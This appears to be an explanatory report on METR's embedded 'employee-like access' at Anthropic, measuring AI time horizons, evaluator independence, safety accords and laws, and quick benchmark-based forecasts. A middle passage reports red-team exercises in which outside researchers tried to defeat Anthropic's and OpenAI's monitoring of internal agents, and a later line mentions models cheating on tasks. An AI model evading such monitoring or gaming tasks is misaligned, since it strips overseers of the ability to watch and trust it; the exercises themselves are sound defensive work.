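Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes reports that the team's six members received company equipment and a place to work. Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories defined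 in advance, and it decides what information falls into them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the purpose of embedded evaluators a month earlier. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says they verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training process. The passage does not mention measuring time horizons, though evaluators with this access should find that easier.

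Standing access mainly saves preparation time. An evaluator who already works with a company's systems doesn't need to negotiate access or set up and debug a connection for each new model. The evaluator can also learn which scaffolds and settings the company's staff find most effective, which should reduce the risk of poor elicitation.

In the invented example of Model A, standing access would have removed the whole publication lag of 45 days but none of the internal lead of 68 days. An embedded evaluator who started on 1 February, when staff first used the model, and needed two weeks would have had the result by 15 February, but the public would not have seen it on METR's chart until the model's release on 10 April.

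To shorten the lead for readers as well, evaluators have to publish something about unreleased models. METR's November report did this by estimating how fast Anthropic's models were improving without announcing a particular product. An evaluator with access to several companies' internal models could similarly publish the longest time horizon among them on a fixed date, without naming the model or its developer. The four-company study is a partial precedent, since METR combined information from competitors in a report the companies had no right to approve.

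We don't yet have evidence that embedded staff can measure a time horizon faster. The November investigation began two months before Anthropic announced the arrangement, and METR did not test unreleased models for it. Other embedded projects were narrower. One METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and in October METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Both found new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that companies can let outsiders work on sensitive systems, but little evidence of how quickly outsiders could complete a full measurement.

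Another difficulty is that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, as Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said in October, according to EconoTimes. Solaiman also pointed out that a weaker model with a better scaffold can outperform a stronger model. If METR switched to each company's best internal scaffold, its estimates would be closer to what the company can actually do, but part of any jump on the chart would come from the switch. METR could measure that part by running both scaffolds for a while, which would double the number of runs.

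### Trade secrets and security

Companies worry that an evaluator with this much access will reveal something that helps a competitor, though this concern applies much less to a time horizon than to training methods. Cotra argues that secrecy has a downside for safety. Companies find it socially and legally difficult to share details with competitors in private, so publication is the main way they learn how others handle problems such as monitoring.

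The risk of theft is a harder objection to answer, because attackers who cannot get into an AI company may find it easier to break into a small nonprofit. In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents that it considered near misses. In March, attackers stole a key to public models. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident, and it has since increased its spending on security.

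METR already had fairly strong protections. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes physical security keys or similar logins and a list of approved devices. Outside experts advise METR on security, and it conducts tests and audits at least once a year. The May incident shows that one mistake can still create a vulnerability.

Employee-like access may be safer in this respect than a connection from outside. If evaluators work on the company's equipment, the transcripts and documents can stay on the company's systems, where its security team protects them. But the evaluators then depend on the company for their computers and tools as well as for the models.

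### The dispute over METR's independence

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority. The essay appeared on 16 September, after Amodei's pledge but a month before Anthropic announced the details.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR with candor but questions its independence, arguing that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

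Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, which are the main product those companies sell. Gyges traces a less direct link through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the center where METR began and a program at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects Coefficient intended that money for METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

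METR's disclosures partly address this. Besides banning donations from AI companies' employees, METR has a policy of reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in each assessment. Its funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. If the RAND money is part of that total, it is about 14%, which is substantial but not enough to give one funder control.

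Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent and to have expertise in assessing frontier models. METR's expertise is hard to dispute. It meets Anthropic's test of financial independence if free tokens don't count as support, but it meets the test of operational independence less well because it needs developers' help to study unreleased models. Rules about money also don't solve the separate problem of friendships between evaluators and developers.

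METR has published conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike, including that Anthropic's risk report was inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. This suggests that social ties have not made METR unwilling to criticize. They could still affect smaller decisions, such as whether to press for an answer this week or wait until next month. A time-horizon measurement is less open to such influence than a judgment about risk, because the procedure is fixed and the data are public. A second group running the same private tasks would be a stronger safeguard than any disclosure. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but neither has published a series comparable with METR's.

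The staffing objection is partly right. Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees at METR, against thousands at Anthropic, and six people cannot observe everything that happens in a company that size. Measuring a time horizon takes only a handful of people, though, because software runs most of the evaluation. The staffing gap therefore matters much more for investigating a company's conduct than for keeping time-horizon measurements up to date.

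Gyges's most convincing point is that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee, but those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away. The right to publish without a veto is valuable while the access lasts, but it does not require Anthropic to provide access next year. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

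### Pledges and laws

Rules could make access less dependent on goodwill, but so far they rarely include the details that would speed up a measurement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the most recent example. It uses the Trump administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

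- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses them.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord created no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding, and it had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

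Auditors under the accord examine a company's controls rather than measuring its models. Those controls include monitoring the models' capabilities, so an auditor could check whether the company's own measurements are sound and whether they show faster progress. But according to Mascellino, the reports go to the board, so the public would learn of an acceleration from them only if the company or the auditor chose to publish.

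Another question is who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. Cotra has a more basic doubt about auditing, which is that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify cleanly. Cotra would therefore rather have outside groups produce new evidence than certify existing claims.

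Two older sets of rules go further in some respects. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions, and for adequate access, time and computing power. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though it does not require outside evaluation. Developers must also send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

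| | Minimum access window | Computing power | Internal models | Publication date for outside results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | Not specified | Controls apply during training | None |
| EU code of practice | "Adequate" time, with no binding number of days | "Adequate" | Evaluation before release | None |
| California's SB 53 | None | Not specified | Regular summaries to the state, not the public | None; the developer reports at launch |

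SB 53 comes closest to a calendar for internal models, but the information comes from the developer and goes to officials.

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals that would each set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer. None is law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. That would answer Gyges's objection about authority. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best time horizon would grow 32-fold in that time.

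A rule meant to speed up measurement would have to set both the access window and the computing power. By the rough estimate given earlier, measuring one time horizon can take up to 32 billion tokens. To use that many in ten days, an evaluator needs about 2.2 million tokens a minute. If the company allowed only 500,000 a minute, the same runs would take 44 days, so the company could comply with a ten-day rule while making it impossible to finish the measurement in time. The rule would also need to specify which snapshot the evaluator gets and when it may publish. Lawmakers could start from AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, to which METR staff have contributed.

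Developers can reasonably object that a minimum window would delay launches. They care about timing, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed when they released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. A four-week window that began only when a model was finished could postpone every launch by four weeks. But staff often use a model for weeks before its release, so evaluators could do much of the testing then and briefly check the final version. A rule that applied to every company would also keep a cautious developer from falling behind a competitor that skipped the test.

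### Quick estimates from other benchmarks

Readers can also estimate a time horizon themselves from scores available at launch. This takes few resources and shortens the publication lag to a few days, but it doesn't address the internal lead unless companies publish scores for unreleased models.

In February 2026, a forecaster tried this for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR published its results. The forecaster started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, added scores from four more benchmarks, and ended up with ten that tested agents or difficult reasoning. The forecaster then fit a line relating capability on this index to the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using eight models that METR measured in 2025. The line matched GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well.

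The new models were harder to forecast because their developers had reported different benchmarks. The analysis could use only one benchmark for both models, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% on it and Opus 4.6 scored 63%. But Opus 4.6 also had an extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test that the index rated the hardest of the ten benchmarks. This raised its predicted horizon far above what the forecaster's followers expected. The forecaster suspected that both companies had chosen flattering benchmarks, and made a personal guess much closer to the followers' average.

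Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. With the new data, the index rated ARC-AGI-2 as easier and a coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as harder. The order of the two models reversed, although nobody had tested either of them again:

| | Followers' average | Forecaster's first guess | Model's ranking after the new data | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | Slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.5 hours, later corrected to about 12 |
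| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours | Slightly above Opus 4.6 | Below Opus 4.6 |

METR published both horizons on 20 February, the day the forecaster added the new analysis. Opus 4.6 set a new record, so the additional data had moved the forecaster's predicted order away from the order METR measured.

The first guess for Opus 4.6 was 28% below METR's corrected value, or about half a doubling. That is respectable, given that METR's standard error for this model was almost a full doubling. On METR's private tasks alone, where Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, the guess was 21% too high. But a single guess, whose accuracy may depend on luck, is a poor test of the method, and the forecaster reached this one by overriding the statistical model, which had correctly predicted that Opus 4.6 would exceed the followers' expectations.

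The time saved was also small, because METR took only 15 days to measure these two models. A quick estimate would have been much more useful for GPT-6 Astra, which went 78 days without a METR measurement, but it would have been less reliable. The conversion into hours depends on past METR measurements, and by then the best models were beyond the range METR could measure precisely. This may be why a later reconstruction from Epoch's index appears to have been much too high.

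Detecting acceleration may not require converting the index into hours. Horizons estimated from another benchmark, WeirdML, were almost four times as long as METR's but had a similar doubling time, of about five months. A constant error of that size would not hide a change in slope. Readers who want an early warning could therefore check whether the index's growth has changed, provided that somebody independent runs the benchmarks and enough of them are still hard. They could then use METR's slower measurements to check whether the change also appears on long tasks.

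### The evaluator's own capacity

METR would still struggle to keep up even if every company gave it pre-release access. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and similar organizations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. They have trouble building benchmarks fast enough and running all the evaluations that companies and governments request. New access agreements could make this worse in the short run, because each one adds work for the same people.

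Money is probably no longer the main constraint. In late 2025, METR said it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main areas of work, or about $15 million in total. It later raised $71 million in commitments, more than four times that amount. Paying people $50 an hour to attempt a hundred 160-hour tasks, with two attempts at each, would cost $1.6 million, or about 2% of the commitments. It is harder to find 200 suitable experts who can spare a month and to design a hundred tasks that models cannot cheat on.

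METR can do this work in advance, but it has to guess how long the tasks will need to be. Almost ten months passed between its suites of January and November 2026. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best horizon grows about sevenfold in that time. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, so a suite meant to last ten months needs enough tasks of around 280 hours, or seven working weeks. If the doubling time halved, the suite would run out of long enough tasks in five months, when rapid progress would make measurements most useful to readers.
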